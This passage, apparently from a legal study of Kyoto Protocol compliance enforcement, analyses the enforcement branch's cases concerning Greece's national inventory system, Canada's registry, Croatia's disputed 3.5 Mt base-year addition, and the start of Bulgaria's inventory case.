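The final decision gave Greece three months to submit a plan for maintaining its national system through transitions and supporting a new visit by reviewers. Greece submitted the plan on 16 July, a day before the deadline.

The Greek Ministry for the Environment's *Plan under Section XV of Annex to Decision 27/CMP.1* (2008) mostly describes the new system as it already stood, but it also covers continuity. The observatory had handed over its special reports and its calculation files for every sector, and had gone through its data and methods with the ministry and the university at a meeting on 20 and 21 March. Future contractors would have to deliver the same kind of material and train ministry staff. To explain the breach, the ministry wrote mainly that the reviewers had arrived during a reorganisation meant to improve the system. It did not explain why it had let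 one contract end before settling who would take over. Apart from the arrangements for the visit, the plan's only timetable was the yearly inventory cycle.

The branch considered the plan on 7 October, with Greek officials present to answer questions, and found it insufficient. The UNFCCC Compliance Committee's *Decision on the Review and Assessment of the Plan Submitted* (2008) does not identify the missing information. The branch asked Greece to submit, as early as possible, a revised plan that explicitly addressed the required elements.

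### The return visit and reinstatement

By then, the more important review had already taken place. A new team of six experts, none of whom had advised the branch in the spring, worked in Athens from 8 to 13 September 2008. They met almost all the staff from the ministry and the university and discussed every aspect of the system with them, which the previous team had been unable to do. UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the greenhouse gas inventories of Greece* (2008) sets out their findings.

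The ministry now kept the central archive. It gave the university a copy at the start of each cycle, and the university returned it at the end with all the new data and calculations, so a departing contractor could no longer take the only working version. Members of the ministry's climate team had alternates to cover staff turnover, and the university's five-year contract required it to build up the ministry's own expertise. A ministerial circular defined each body's role and set out how work would continue during a transition. Reviewers later relied on this circular most heavily when they judged the arrangements fully operational, but it was dated 21 April 2008, four days after the branch's final decision.

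The visit also gave the branch evidence it could not have obtained from the inventory alone. The reviewers had noticed inconsistencies between the tables and the written report. Greek staff showed them a signed quality-control form confirming that the compilers had already found many of the same errors after submission and intended to correct them. The errors still counted against the inventory, but the form showed that quality control was working.

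The reviewers found faults in the inventory itself, including underestimates and overestimates, gaps in the data on landfills and sewage, and thin explanations of methods. Greece said it had left some items out mainly because it lacked time, as the contract with the university was signed only in February. On 30 September it sent corrected figures, which added 73,100 tonnes to the base-year total of almost 107 Mt and 4,000 tonnes to the 2006 total. The reviewers still made 15 key recommendations. Two concerned items on Filliger's list: the energy and industry figures were not fully consistent over time, partly because Greece had used better plant data only from 2005 onwards, and there was no proper plan for improving the inventory.

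None of this led to a new case. The team considered the inventory much better than earlier ones, concluded that Greece had the capacity to plan, prepare and submit inventories on time, and raised no question of implementation. Reviewers judged the national system sound in 2008 despite the inventory's flaws, although a good inventory had not been enough to establish this in 2007.

The secretariat forwarded the review report to the committee on 20 October. A week later, Greece submitted its revised plan and asked for its eligibility back. On 13 November, the branch granted the request by consensus, with Lefeber taking part. The UNFCCC Compliance Committee's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X* (2008) relied chiefly on the reviewers' conclusions about staff, archives and continuity, and noted that the revised plan now covered the required points. The suspension had lasted 210 days, and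 for the first 144 of them Greece was waiting for the reviewers to arrive.

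## Canada and the registry completed during the proceedings

Canada's case reached the Compliance Committee on 14 April 2008, three days before the final decision against Greece. It concerned Canada's national registry, not its emissions inventory. Press coverage blurred the difference. Reuters' *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* described alleged violations of rules on accounting for greenhouse gases. India Environment Portal's *Canada Facing Kyoto Probe Over Greenhouse Gases* (2008) referred to rules on registering emissions, but it also compared the registry, more accurately, to a bank's computerised accounts.

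According to UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Canada* (2008), the review team visited Ottawa from 5 to 10 November 2007, commended Canada for its national system and judged the inventory accurate. The team questioned a number of estimates, which Canada revised twice in the following weeks. The revisions lowered Canada's base-year emissions from 598.9 to 594.0 Mt and reduced its assigned amount by 23.1 million units. The team agreed with the new figures, so the inventory questions never reached the enforcement branch.

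### What the reviewers found missing

Canada had submitted its initial report on 15 March 2007, about two and a half months late. The report should have described the registry under 13 headings, including its database, security measures and test results, but it covered none of them. When the reviewers asked, Canada named the registry's administrator and gave partial information on five other points.

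Canada had no registry when the reviewers visited in November. When they published their report on 11 April 2008, Canada still had no registry that had "initialised" with the international transaction log, which meant passing the tests required before the two could exchange data. The secretariat normally summarised those tests in an independent assessment report and sent it to the review team. There was no such report for Canada, so the reviewers had nothing to assess. They listed the registry as a question of implementation.

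A state without a working registry could not hold or buy units, and Canada was likely to need them. Its emissions in 2004 were 26.8 per cent above the base year, against a target of 6 per cent below it. Reuters reported that the Canadian government had already called the target unachievable.

### A late start and a fast finish

Canada acknowledged the delay and attributed it to domestic procurement procedures. The Government of Canada's *Written Submission of Canada* (2008) dates the first step to 5 July 2007, when Environment Canada asked suppliers for information shortly after the government had announced a new climate plan. That was six months after Canada should have described its registry to the secretariat. Procurement rules may explain how long the work took, but they don't explain why Canada started so late.

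Once the contract was signed, the work went quickly, and most of the testing took place while the case was under way:

| Date | Work on the registry | Review and proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2007 | Environment Canada asks suppliers for information | |
| 5–10 November | It calls for bids on 8 November | Reviewers visit Ottawa |
| 14 February 2008 | It awards the contract | |
| 11 April | | The reviewers' report appears |
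| 2 May | | The branch decides to proceed |
| 9 May | The registry passes a test of its encrypted connection | |
| 22 May | | Canada requests a hearing |
| 29 May | The registry passes the tests of its functions with the log | |
| 4 June | Canada sends its last documents to the log's service desk | |
| 5 June | | Canada files its written submission |
| 12 June | The secretariat publishes the independent assessment | |
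| 14 June | | The branch hears Canada and the experts |
| 15 June | | The branch decides not to proceed further |

The contractor, Perrin Quarles Associates, had already built New Zealand's registry and the central registry for one of the Protocol's credit schemes. The Canadian work took 15 weeks from the award of the contract to the last functional test.

The timetable also helped Canada. The branch reserved 14 to 16 June for its meeting, but it would have met on 28 to 30 May if Canada had given up its written submission, according to documents that UNFCCC reprinted in the committee's annual report. On the earlier dates, Canada would have had no independent assessment to show. The expert review had also overrun its one-year limit by almost a month. If it had finished on time and the case had taken just as long, the branch would have had to decide in mid-May, before the registry passed its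 functional tests.

### What the independent assessment tested

The branch had seen early that the assessment might settle the case. On 21 May, three weeks before the assessment was published, the branch asked its invited experts how far such a report could resolve the question.

Sturt, Halleux and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Assessment Report (IAR) Procedure*, describe how the secretariat produced these reports, in a later edition of a procedure it had first issued in 2007. An outside team appointed by the secretariat evaluated a new registry in three ways:

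- **Documents.** The assessors scored the state's plans for operating and securing the registry, using red, amber and green.
- **Connectivity.** They tested the network connection to the log, which the registry either passed or failed.
- **Interoperability.** They ran a set of functional tests, each with a pass or fail, to check that the registry and the log could process transactions together.

The log's administrator at the secretariat then turned the results into a report for non-specialists and let the state comment on the draft. The assessment was therefore independent of the state, though not of the secretariat. Only the connection and the functions were tested directly. For security and data recovery, the assessors relied on the state's written description of its own arrangements.

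Canada's submission said that two members of staff, one of them a supervisor, had to approve every transaction. The software would not send the log any transaction that took Canada below its commitment period reserve, and it recorded every change to the database along with the user's name. The disaster recovery plan was less detailed. Canada intended to restore the data from backups. It considered this adequate while the registry had no outside users, and planned to reconsider as traffic grew.

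The assessors concluded that the registry had adequate transaction procedures, security measures and arrangements for data storage and recovery. They called it "sufficiently compliant" with the registry requirements. The documents showed some minor limitations in its readiness, which Canada was to correct before the registry went live. The passages quoted in the branch's decision do not identify these limitations.

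The assessment did not establish how the registry would perform in use or whether Canada would publish the required information about accounts and transactions. Neither duty applied until a registry was operating. In the 2015 edition, Sturt and colleagues set a deadline for the first assessment of five months after the reviewers' visit. Canada's assessment was two months late by that standard, but the procedure did not prevent the branch from using it.

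### What the experts said and the branch decided

Canada opened the meeting in Bonn by asking the branch to take the two-day-old assessment into account. Two of the four experts, Audun Rosland of Norway and Tatiana Tugui of Moldova, had led the review in Ottawa. The others were Branca Americano of Brazil and Marco Sereno of Belgium, whom the branch consulted in particular about the assessment, according to the UNFCCC's report on the meeting.

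According to UNFCCC's *Decision not to proceed further* (2008), the experts advised that Canada's written description, together with the independent assessment, "would have enabled a technical assessment" that Canada had established a registry able to perform the required functions and meet the data standards. A review team with both documents could therefore have reached a favourable conclusion. The experts had not repeated the tests. They relied on the test results in the independent assessment combined with Canada's submission, which supplied the description missing from its initial report.

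On 15 June, 62 days after the committee received the question, the branch decided by consensus not to proceed further. It concluded that the registry's status had "resulted in non-compliance" on the date of the review report, but that there was now "a sufficient factual basis to avert a finding of non-compliance".

This was a reasonable use of the evidence. Canada had to have a registry that met a technical standard, and most of that standard could be tested in a few weeks. Greece had failed to show that it had fixed its problem because the doubts concerned the continuity of an institution, for which no comparable test existed.

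The decision also made Canada eligible to trade sooner. Under the 16-month rule, it would have become eligible in mid-July, but the rules allowed an earlier date if the branch decided not to proceed with any question about eligibility. The secretariat therefore listed Canada as eligible from 9 a.m. on 16 June.

Canada could not yet use that right. In its comments on the draft review report, it had expected the registry to go live by the second week of July 2008, but at the hearing it said the end of 2008 or the beginning of 2009. Kadinov (2010), in *Standard Independent Assessment Report*, records that the registry went live on 12 February 2010, almost 20 months after the decision, and that it had processed no transactions before the end of 2009. He found no problem with it and noted that Canada had meanwhile set up a disaster recovery site. The branch knew in 2008 that the registry was not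 yet live, and the assessors had advised that this was no bar, so it had not overlooked a breach. But it required only that Canada have a registry capable of trading, and Canada, which later withdrew from the Protocol, met that requirement long before its registry was in use.

### Whether the branch could judge the past

Canada welcomed the result but objected to the reasoning. On 11 July it sent the branch what it called a further written submission, asking the branch to delete the statement that Canada had been in non-compliance in April. The UNFCCC reprinted the submission in the annual report.

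Canada first relied on the present tense in two provisions. The branch was responsible for determining whether a state "is not in compliance", and the rule on consequences applied once it had determined that a state "is not in compliance". Canada argued that the only issue before the branch was therefore the current state of the registry, which the branch could decide without commenting on an earlier date. Canada also objected to the phrase about averting a finding of non-compliance, because the procedure existed to establish whether there was any non-compliance. It proposed a sentence saying that the registry had "raised a question of implementation" which "has now been resolved". With that wording, Canada would have acknowledged that the reviewers had raised a question without conceding that they had been right.

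In support, Canada cited the experts' advice, but in stronger terms than the branch had recorded. In the branch's record, the experts said the information *would have enabled* an assessment, while Canada's submission described it as information that *confirms* that the registry met the requirements.

The compliance procedures that UNFCCC circulated at Marrakech in 2001 support Canada's reading. Under them, the branch finds that a state "is not in compliance" by adopting a preliminary finding. A decision not to proceed further that also contains a conclusion of non-compliance seems to mix the two outcomes. A preliminary finding would have given Canada a chance to reply, which it did not have before this conclusion was published.

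But the present tense does not settle which date matters. A review team describes a problem as it stands when the team finishes its report, and the procedures do not require the branch to ignore that date. A decision not to proceed must include "conclusions and reasons", just as a preliminary finding must. The branch could hardly have explained why it opened a case in May and closed it in June without saying what had changed. The rule on consequences also required it to consider the frequency of a breach, which means looking at the past.

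The better reading is that the branch could describe the earlier breach in its reasons but could not impose consequences for a breach that the state had cured. The branch did roughly this, since its formal determination, in a separate paragraph, was only that it would not proceed further. Canada had a fair point about the wording, because the branch could have said that the registry did not meet the guidelines in April without using its term for a formal finding. There was little to dispute about the facts, as Canada had admitted the delay and had written in its submission of 5 June that the registry was "now" in accordance with its obligations.

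The choice of reading could decide a case in which there was only weak evidence that the state had corrected its breach. If an earlier breach counted, any remaining doubt went against the state, as it had in Greece's case. Under Canada's reading, only a current breach counted, so the branch would have had to establish that the breach still existed on the day of its decision.

The branch never ruled on the argument. Canada had relied on the rule that lets a state reply in an expedited case within four weeks of being notified. The wording gave the argument some support, because the notification in that rule covers decisions not to proceed as well as preliminary findings. But the corresponding rule in the ordinary procedure allows a further submission only after a preliminary finding, and the deadline for a final decision in an expedited case refers to the ordinary rule.

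The chairperson considered the case closed. UNFCCC's *Information note* (2008) reports that Canada was told the decision of 15 June had concluded the proceedings, but that it could ask to have its text annexed to the committee's annual report. The secretariat received Canada's request for this on 31 July. The annual report reprints the decision with the disputed passage intact, followed by Canada's request to delete it.

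## Croatia and the 3.5 million tonnes added to its base year

Unlike in the Greek and Canadian cases, reviewers accepted Croatia's national system, its registry and, after some corrections, its inventory. They still raised two questions of implementation, because Croatia had added 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions before calculating its assigned amount. The Compliance Committee received the case on 27 August 2009.

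The two sides agreed that Croatia had emitted 31,321,790 tonnes in 1990, its base year, and nobody suggested that the additional 3.5 Mt had come from Croatian territory. They disagreed over whether the Protocol allowed Croatia to count the extra tonnes in its base year. When reviewers and a state dispute an estimate, better data or a better method may show which figure is closer to the truth. In this case the branch had to interpret the treaty, because there was no faulty figure to adjust and more data would not have helped.

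### Power plants across the border

Until 1991, Croatia was part of Yugoslavia, which ran a single electricity system and built its coal-fired power plants close to the mines. In its written submission to the branch, Croatia (2009) explained that it had therefore invested in plants in Serbia and in Bosnia and Herzegovina and received electricity from them under long-term contracts. It put the corresponding emissions at about 4.2 Mt. In 1990, only 27 per cent of the electricity that Croatia consumed came from fossil-fuelled plants on its own territory. (In its later appeal, the government wrote that all the rest had come from other republics, but this leaves out the hydroelectric plants in the appeal's own chart of the country's supply.)

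A national inventory covers only emissions within the state's borders, so Croatia's figure for 1990 did not include the 4.2 Mt. When Yugoslavia broke up, Croatia lost much of its share in the plants abroad. If it burned more fuel at home to replace their output, the new emissions would count in full against its limit, which was based on a 1990 figure that left out the emissions from those plants. Other former communist states had dealt with an unrepresentative 1990 by choosing an earlier base year. That would not have helped Croatia, because its coal power had come from the other republics in earlier years too.

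In 2001, Croatia asked for special treatment under Article 4(6) of the UN climate convention, the Protocol's parent treaty. The article allows former communist states some flexibility in meeting their commitments, including in which past emissions level they use as a reference. According to *Special circumstances of Croatia under Article 4, paragraph 6, of the Convention* (UNFCCC, 2002), the convention's scientific advisory body considered the request at two successive sessions. In 2005, the convention's conference agreed to give Croatia some flexibility but did not decide its form or size.

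In May 2006, delegates in Bonn discussed a draft decision on Croatia's base year for the Protocol's governing body, the meeting of the Parties, to adopt. They still could not reach consensus, according to *SB 24 & AWG Highlights*, and postponed the matter until November (UNFCCC, *Level of emissions for the base year of Croatia*, 2006).

On 17 November 2006, governments settled the amount at the convention's conference in Nairobi. Decision 7/CP.12 allowed Croatia to add 3.5 Mt to its 1990 emissions "for implementation of its commitments under Article 4, paragraph 2, of the Convention". Article 4(2) contains the convention's own commitments on emissions, which governments had judged inadequate in 1995 and negotiated the Protocol to strengthen. The decision does not mention the Kyoto Protocol. According to Croatia's appeal, the European Union's delegation said after the vote that Croatia could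 not use the decision to comply with its Kyoto target.

Croatia ratified the Protocol the following April. It said that it had done so only because the decision had put the target within reach.

### What the addition was worth

Croatia had to keep its average yearly emissions in 2008–2012 to 95 per cent of its base-year level. The reviewers calculated its assigned amount from its measured emissions alone:

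5 × 0.95 × 31,321,790 = 148,778,503 units

Croatia included the additional tonnes:

5 × 0.95 × (31,321,790 + 3,500,000) = 165,403,503 units

The dispute was therefore over 5 × 0.95 × 3,500,000, or 16,625,000 units. UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Croatia* (2009) gives three sets of figures:

| | Croatia's initial report | Croatia after corrections | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
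| Emissions in 1990 (tonnes) | 32,527,325 | 31,321,790 | 31,321,790 |
| Addition (tonnes) | 3,500,000 | 3,500,000 | none |
| Assigned amount (units) | 171,129,792 | 165,403,503 | 148,778,503 |
| Commitment period reserve (units) | 147,159,297 | 148,863,153 | 133,900,653 |

The corrections in the second column came from an ordinary technical review. The review team visited Zagreb in October 2008 and found methods and emission factors that might overstate the base year or understate recent emissions. Croatia recalculated its 1990 emissions, which lowered them by 1.2 Mt, and lost 5.7 million units as a result. The reviewers described Croatia's answers as timely and thorough and recommended no adjustments. Croatia accepted this loss without a formal dispute but refused to give up the 16.6 million units that depended on decision 7/CP.12.

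The second question of implementation, on the commitment period reserve, followed from the first. The reserve was the lower of 90 per cent of the assigned amount and five times Croatia's 2006 emissions, which came to 152.9 million tonnes. The 90 per cent figure was lower on either calculation, at 133,900,653 tonnes using the reviewers' assigned amount and 148,863,153 using Croatia's.

Because the reserve rose with the assigned amount, Croatia could have sold only about 1.7 million of the 16.6 million extra units. This somewhat supports its assurance that the addition would not leave it with a surplus. The units would still have allowed Croatia to emit 16.6 Mt more over the five years, and no other state would have given up a matching amount. Decision 7/CP.12 had expressly left the historical emissions of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Serbia, and Montenegro unchanged.

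Croatia needed the units to cover its own emissions. In 2007, it emitted 32.4 Mt, which was 2 per cent below its yearly target with the addition and 8.8 per cent above it without. Without the addition, it expected to exceed its limit by 21 to 25 Mt over the commitment period. With the 30 per cent penalty for missing a target, it would have had to make up about 30 Mt, almost a full year's emissions. On these projections, Croatia would have been 4 to 8 Mt short even with the addition, and it accepted that it would need further measures either way.

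### How the branch read the Protocol

Technical experts had little to contribute. The branch invited three, all from the team that had reviewed Croatia, and heard from one at its October meeting in Bangkok. The team had already stressed in its report that its assessment was technical and that it could not address matters outside its mandate.

The branch adopted its preliminary finding by consensus on 13 October 2009. Croatia replied on 12 November, and on 26 November the branch confirmed the finding in full, with nine members in favour and one abstaining. The case took 91 days. Croatia had submitted its initial report on 27 August 2008, so under the 16-month rule it would have become eligible to trade a month after the final decision.

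The branch started from the general rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and interpret treaties. Under that rule, a treaty's words take their ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The branch was "not persuaded" that it needed another method.

The branch then turned to Article 3(5) of the Protocol, which lets former communist states use a base year or period other than 1990. Its first sentence covers states whose base year the convention's conference had set under decision 9/CP.2 in 1996. That decision let four states use other years: Bulgaria and Romania 1989, Poland 1988, and Hungary the average of 1985 to 1987. Certain other states may propose a different historical year, but the meeting of the Parties has to accept it. The branch read Article 3(5) as allowing a state to choose a different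 year, but not to keep 1990 and add tonnes to that year's emissions.

Article 3(6) allows more general flexibility, but only for commitments outside Article 3, and only if the meeting of the Parties grants it. Croatia could not rely on this provision either, because its target and assigned amount both came under Article 3.

The branch also held that a decision under the convention could not apply directly under the Protocol, because the convention's conference and the meeting of the Parties were "two distinct decision-making bodies". Every member of the Protocol was also a member of the convention, but that did not make decisions under one treaty apply under the other. Without a decision by the meeting of the Parties, Croatia had no basis for adding the 3.5 Mt.

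The branch acknowledged that the meeting of the Parties had not yet addressed the consequences of Yugoslavia's break-up for Croatia. It said it could not do so itself, and in both the preliminary finding and the final decision it suggested that Croatia raise the issue with the meeting.

### Croatia's appeal to purpose and fairness

Croatia called this reading "purely grammatical". It argued that the Protocol existed to carry out the convention and that the branch should have read the two together. The convention calls for an equitable approach that considers each state's responsibilities and capabilities. On this view, Article 3(5) was meant to give former communist states a fair starting point, and changing the base year was only one way to do that.

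Croatia also argued from the text of Article 3(5), which refers to decision 9/CP.2. That decision lists four base years, but it also invites further requests and asks states to specify the kind of flexibility they want, giving the choice of a base year as one of several examples. Decision 7/CP.12 recalls decision 9/CP.2. Croatia therefore claimed that its addition came under the first sentence of Article 3(5) and needed no further approval.

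The branch answered this argument, though briefly. Article 3(5) requires a state whose "base year or period" came from decision 9/CP.2 to use "that base year or period". It does not adopt every kind of flexibility that might follow from the decision. Croatia's base year was 1990 with or without the extra tonnes. The article's purpose might justify reading an unclear phrase generously, but Croatia's argument required the word "year" to cover a quantity of emissions.

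Croatia also cited Articles 7 and 8 of the Protocol, under which states must submit their inventories, and reviewers must examine them, in accordance with relevant decisions of the convention's conference. It cited the accounting rules in decision 13/CMP.1 too, which also refer to such decisions. The branch did not discuss these provisions and replied only that the use of decision 7/CP.12 did not follow from "any of the provisions" of the Protocol. They would probably not have changed the result, because they cover the preparation, reporting and review of inventories, and the 3.5 Mt was not an inventory estimate. But they showed that some decisions under the convention had effects under the Protocol, and the branch should have explained why decision 7/CP.12 did not.

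Croatia also called the result absurd, saying that refusing the addition would reduce its electricity supply to the level of demand in 1974 and that it had been exceeding its Kyoto target since 2005. Both claims were exaggerated. The Protocol limited emissions rather than electricity use, and a state could buy units, at least while it was eligible to trade. The target covered only 2008 to 2012, so no state could have breached it in 2005.

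Croatia asked what decision 7/CP.12 was for if it did not apply to the Kyoto target. This question was harder to dismiss, because governments had negotiated for five years over a precise number of tonnes. The branch answered that the decision had "ongoing relevance" to Croatia's commitments under the convention. It did not explain what practical difference the addition made there. Croatia's frustration is understandable, but the decision's stated purpose is limited to the convention. The dispute over the Kyoto version in May and the European Union's reported statement in November suggest that the compromise gave Croatia less than it had hoped for.

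Croatia's position on the branch's powers was inconsistent. In its November reply, it argued that the branch could not interpret Article 3(5) or decline to apply a decision of the convention's conference, but also that the branch had direct authority to correct the accounts in Croatia's favour through its powers over disputed adjustments and transactions. Neither power applied, because the reviewers had recommended no adjustment and there was no transaction to correct. The branch did have jurisdiction over eligibility, which depended on a correctly calculated assigned amount, and it could not check that calculation without deciding what belonged in the base year.

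### Slovenia and Iceland

Croatia's complaint about equal treatment was more difficult for the branch. Croatia pointed out that six other states had received special terms from the convention's conference, and that reviewers had applied those terms under the Protocol without asking the meeting of the Parties to confirm them. The branch had a good answer for Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania, because Article 3(5) refers to the decision that set their base years, but that answer didn't apply to Slovenia and Iceland.

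In 1998, a year after governments adopted the Protocol, the convention's conference allowed Slovenia to use 1986 as its base year. Slovenia was not one of the four states in decision 9/CP.2, so on the branch's reading of Article 3(5), it would have needed approval from the meeting of the Parties. Croatia said that Slovenia had never obtained this approval and that Slovenia's reviewers had not objected.

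In the preliminary finding, the branch observed that Slovenia had not added tonnes to its base year. This distinguished Slovenia's concession from Croatia's, since Article 3(5) allows the use of a different base year. But it did not explain why Slovenia needed only a decision by the convention's conference, while Croatia needed one from the meeting of the Parties.

Iceland's concession came from decision 14/CP.7 of 2001, which is written in general terms, though Croatia described it as tailor-made for Iceland. The decision let a state with very small total emissions exclude from its national total the process emissions of a large new industrial plant that used renewable energy. The state could exclude only the emissions that would push it over its assigned amount, up to an average of 1.6 Mt a year. Croatia argued that this had the same effect as raising Iceland's limit by 1.6 Mt.

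Croatia's comparison with Iceland was largely right in practical terms. A state can stay within its limit by getting a larger allowance or by counting fewer of its emissions, and the atmosphere receives the same amount of gas either way. The branch correctly replied that Iceland had added nothing to its base year, but this addressed only the form of the concession. The wording of the two decisions distinguishes the cases better. Decision 14/CP.7 refers to the first commitment period, to states listed in the Protocol's annex of targets and to their assigned amounts, so governments plainly meant it to apply under Kyoto, whereas decision 7/CP.12 refers only to the convention.

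Timing may also explain part of the difference. Governments made their decisions on Slovenia and Iceland before the meeting of the Parties existed. It first met in late 2005, a year before decision 7/CP.12. But at that first meeting, governments adopted other rules they had negotiated earlier under the convention, including the compliance procedures, and they could have confirmed the two concessions in the same way. The branch did not discuss any of this.

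In its final decision, the branch said that the position of Slovenia and Iceland was "not before" it, and that it had no mandate to judge whether the review guidelines and their application ensured equal treatment. The first point was sound, because the branch could not open a case against Slovenia on its own initiative. But Croatia had also cited the two states as evidence of what the Protocol meant. The Vienna Convention, on which the branch relied, requires interpreters to consider how the parties have applied a treaty in practice. The branch could have considered that practice without ruling on whether Slovenia had complied. The reviewers' silence about Slovenia might have been weak evidence of an agreement among governments, especially if the European Union had objected to Croatia's addition, but the branch did not assess it.

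The wider Compliance Committee discussed consistency at its own meeting in Bangkok on 12 and 13 October. According to UNFCCC, it noted that two states in enforcement cases had raised the issue, and it agreed to discuss it again. This discussion concerned future reviews and could not help Croatia.

Croatia made one more argument about fairness in its written submission. It said it had tried to use the rule for single industrial projects and had asked for a larger forest allowance, but other governments had directed it to Article 4(6) instead. It said it had accepted its 5 per cent reduction and a standard forest allowance on the understanding that its special circumstances would be dealt with under that article. If this account is accurate, Croatia gave up other concessions for one that turned out not to count. Only the governments that had made the bargain could repair it, as the branch in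 effect told Croatia.

### The appeal of January 2010

Croatia appealed on 14 January 2010, 44 days after it received notice of the decision and one day before the deadline. Most of the 20-page appeal repeated Croatia's arguments about interpretation and equal treatment, but Croatia also made two complaints about due process.

Croatia's first objection concerned the European Union's statement in Nairobi. In a footnote to its final decision, the branch cited the paragraphs of a 2006 meeting report that, according to Croatia, contained the statement. Croatia objected that the branch had not explained how it understood the statement or given Croatia the chance to respond in writing, as the rules required. The branch declared in the same decision that Croatia had been able to comment on everything.

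This complaint had some merit. The preliminary finding does not mention the statement, so Croatia could not have known from it that the branch would rely on that report. But Croatia acknowledged that the branch had referred to the statement several times before, and its own October submission discussed the European Union's concerns about setting a precedent. The branch's reasoning also stands without the footnote. Croatia overstated the statement's role in calling it an important factor in starting the case, which had begun with the reviewers' report.

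Croatia's second complaint was that an alternate member of the branch had a conflict of interest. This person had belonged to the European Union's delegation in Nairobi and took part in the deliberations on the preliminary finding. The concern was legitimate, because the committee's rules required members to avoid apparent conflicts as well as real ones. But the alternate was not among the nine members who adopted the preliminary finding and took no part in the final decision. Croatia did not mention the conflict in its November reply and first raised it in comments dated 24 December, four weeks after the final decision.

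Croatia's right to appeal was doubtful, because an appeal had to concern Article 3(1), the duty to keep emissions within the assigned amount, and the branch had based its finding on Articles 3(7) and 3(8), which govern how that amount is calculated. UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2012) says that a state could appeal only on issues relating to its 2012 target, and that Croatia's case did not directly concern compliance with that target. The note carries a warning against relying on it for legal interpretation.

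A ruling that removes 16.6 million units could still be said to relate to Article 3(1), because nobody can tell whether a state has kept within its assigned amount without knowing what that amount is. But Croatia had made this harder to argue by telling the branch in November that its powers covered Article 3(1) but not Article 3(5), "which is relevant for the Croatian case". No body ever ruled on whether the appeal was admissible.

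Croatia asked the meeting of the Parties either to confirm that decision 7/CP.12 applied under the Protocol, or to override the branch and send the case back with an instruction to drop it. The first request did not depend on winning an appeal. It asked for the political decision that the branch had invited Croatia to seek, though Croatia had always maintained that it did not need one.

Croatia had until 2 March 2010 to submit a plan for correcting its accounts. On 8 March, it told the branch that it would not submit one because it had appealed. In September, the branch, which had no further sanction to apply, pointed out that its decision still stood and asked the full committee to report the missing plan to the meeting of the Parties.

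Governments began considering the appeal in Cancún at the end of 2010 but did not finish, and they put it on the agenda for the Durban meeting a year later. Croatia withdrew the appeal before that meeting. UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011) reproduces the environment minister's letter, which reached the secretariat on 4 August 2011. The letter cites a government decision of 21 June but gives no reason for it.

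Croatia's application to join the European Union may have contributed to its decision to withdraw the appeal. In its position on the environment chapter of the accession talks, the European Union (2010) stressed the importance of Croatia respecting its commitments under the convention and the Protocol. That passage does not mention the appeal, so the connection is an inference. In Durban, governments noted the withdrawal and closed the matter without ruling on any of Croatia's arguments.

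### Acceptance of the reviewers' figures

Croatia submitted a plan on 11 November 2011, more than 20 months late. It offered to withdraw its disagreement with the reviewers by letter and asked for its eligibility back. A week later, the branch concluded that the plan did not meet all the formal requirements but that the proposed step should resolve the problem. According to the UNFCCC Compliance Committee, the branch suggested that Croatia write to the secretariat asking it to enter the reviewers' figures in the Protocol's accounting database, and that the secretariat write back to confirm it had done so.

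Croatia sent its letter with a revised plan on 27 December, accepting an assigned amount of 148,778,503 units and a reserve of 133,900,653. The secretariat confirmed the entries three days later. On 8 February 2012, the branch restored Croatia's eligibility by consensus, 804 days after suspending it. Croatia could have sent the same letter in December 2009 because, unlike Greece, it didn't have to rebuild an institution or improve an estimate. Greece had needed a new inventory and another visit from reviewers before it could return to trading.

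## Bulgaria and improvements made after the review

Bulgaria's case, like Greece's, was about whether the state had the people and procedures to produce a reliable inventory, whereas Croatia's was about what the treaty meant. The Compliance Committee received Bulgaria's case on 10 March 2010, more than five months after reviewers had visited Sofia. Bulgaria had spent those months signing agreements, hiring staff and starting projects. No reviewer had inspected the results, so the enforcement branch had to decide how much weight to give them.

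Bulgaria had been eligible to trade since 25 November 2008, according to the UNFCCC's *The compliance procedure with respect to Bulgaria* (2011). Greece and Croatia had lost their cases before they became eligible, so Bulgaria was the first state to lose a right to trade that it already held. It also had surplus units, since its emissions in 2007 were 43 per cent below their base-year level, against a target of 8 per cent below.

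### The inventory of 2009

Six experts reviewed Bulgaria's annual submission in Sofia from 28 September to 3 October 2009. UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the annual submission of Bulgaria* (2010) records that one employee of the Executive Environment Agency prepared the whole submission, with very little help in checking it. Only two of the eight bodies in the national system, those covering agriculture and transport, had formal agreements to supply data and support the checks each year.

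Bulgaria had written a quality-control plan and sent it to the other institutions, but the reviewers found very little evidence that anyone was carrying it out, although the waste sector did have a completed checklist. No outside expert reviewed the inventory, and the agency typed or pasted much of its energy data into the tables. The agency began backing up its archive only when the reviewers asked about it during their visit.

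The agency had taken over the inventory in early 2007. It had copied its predecessors' energy estimates for 1988 to 1996 and could not explain how they had made them. For some industrial sources, the staff did not know the reasons for the methods they were using. The resulting faults included these:

| Source | Share of 2007 emissions | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | 2.5% | Verified plant reports under the European Union's emissions trading scheme gave 1.953 Mt, 3 per cent more than the 1.897 Mt in the inventory |
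| Iron and steel | 2.0% | The inventory left out about a third of the coke used in the process |
| Nitric acid | 1.7% | The country had one plant, but the agency did not know what technology it used and applied the lowest default factor for a medium-pressure plant |
| Lime | 1.4% | The agency assumed that all lime was of the high-calcium type and ignored dolomitic lime, which has a higher emission factor |
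| Ammonia | 0.7% | The agency used a factor of 1.2382 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of ammonia instead of the IPCC's 1.5, and could not explain where it came from |

In each case, Bulgaria had probably underreported its emissions or could not rule out that it had. The agency had compared the two cement figures itself and knew they differed, but it neither changed its estimate nor mentioned the comparison in its report. Such gaps directly affected trading because Bulgaria's commitment period reserve was five times its 2007 emissions, or about 379 million units. The cement difference alone would have added about 280,000 units to the reserve.

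The reviewers used their strongest language about forests, noting "with utmost concern" that Bulgaria would face major problems with a new reporting requirement. From April 2010, states had to report emissions and removals from activities such as planting and clearing forest, and Bulgaria had no method for identifying the land where these activities took place. Its forestry agency's data showed 3,000 to 5,000 hectares of new planting a year, yet the inventory contained no land converted to forest after 1991.

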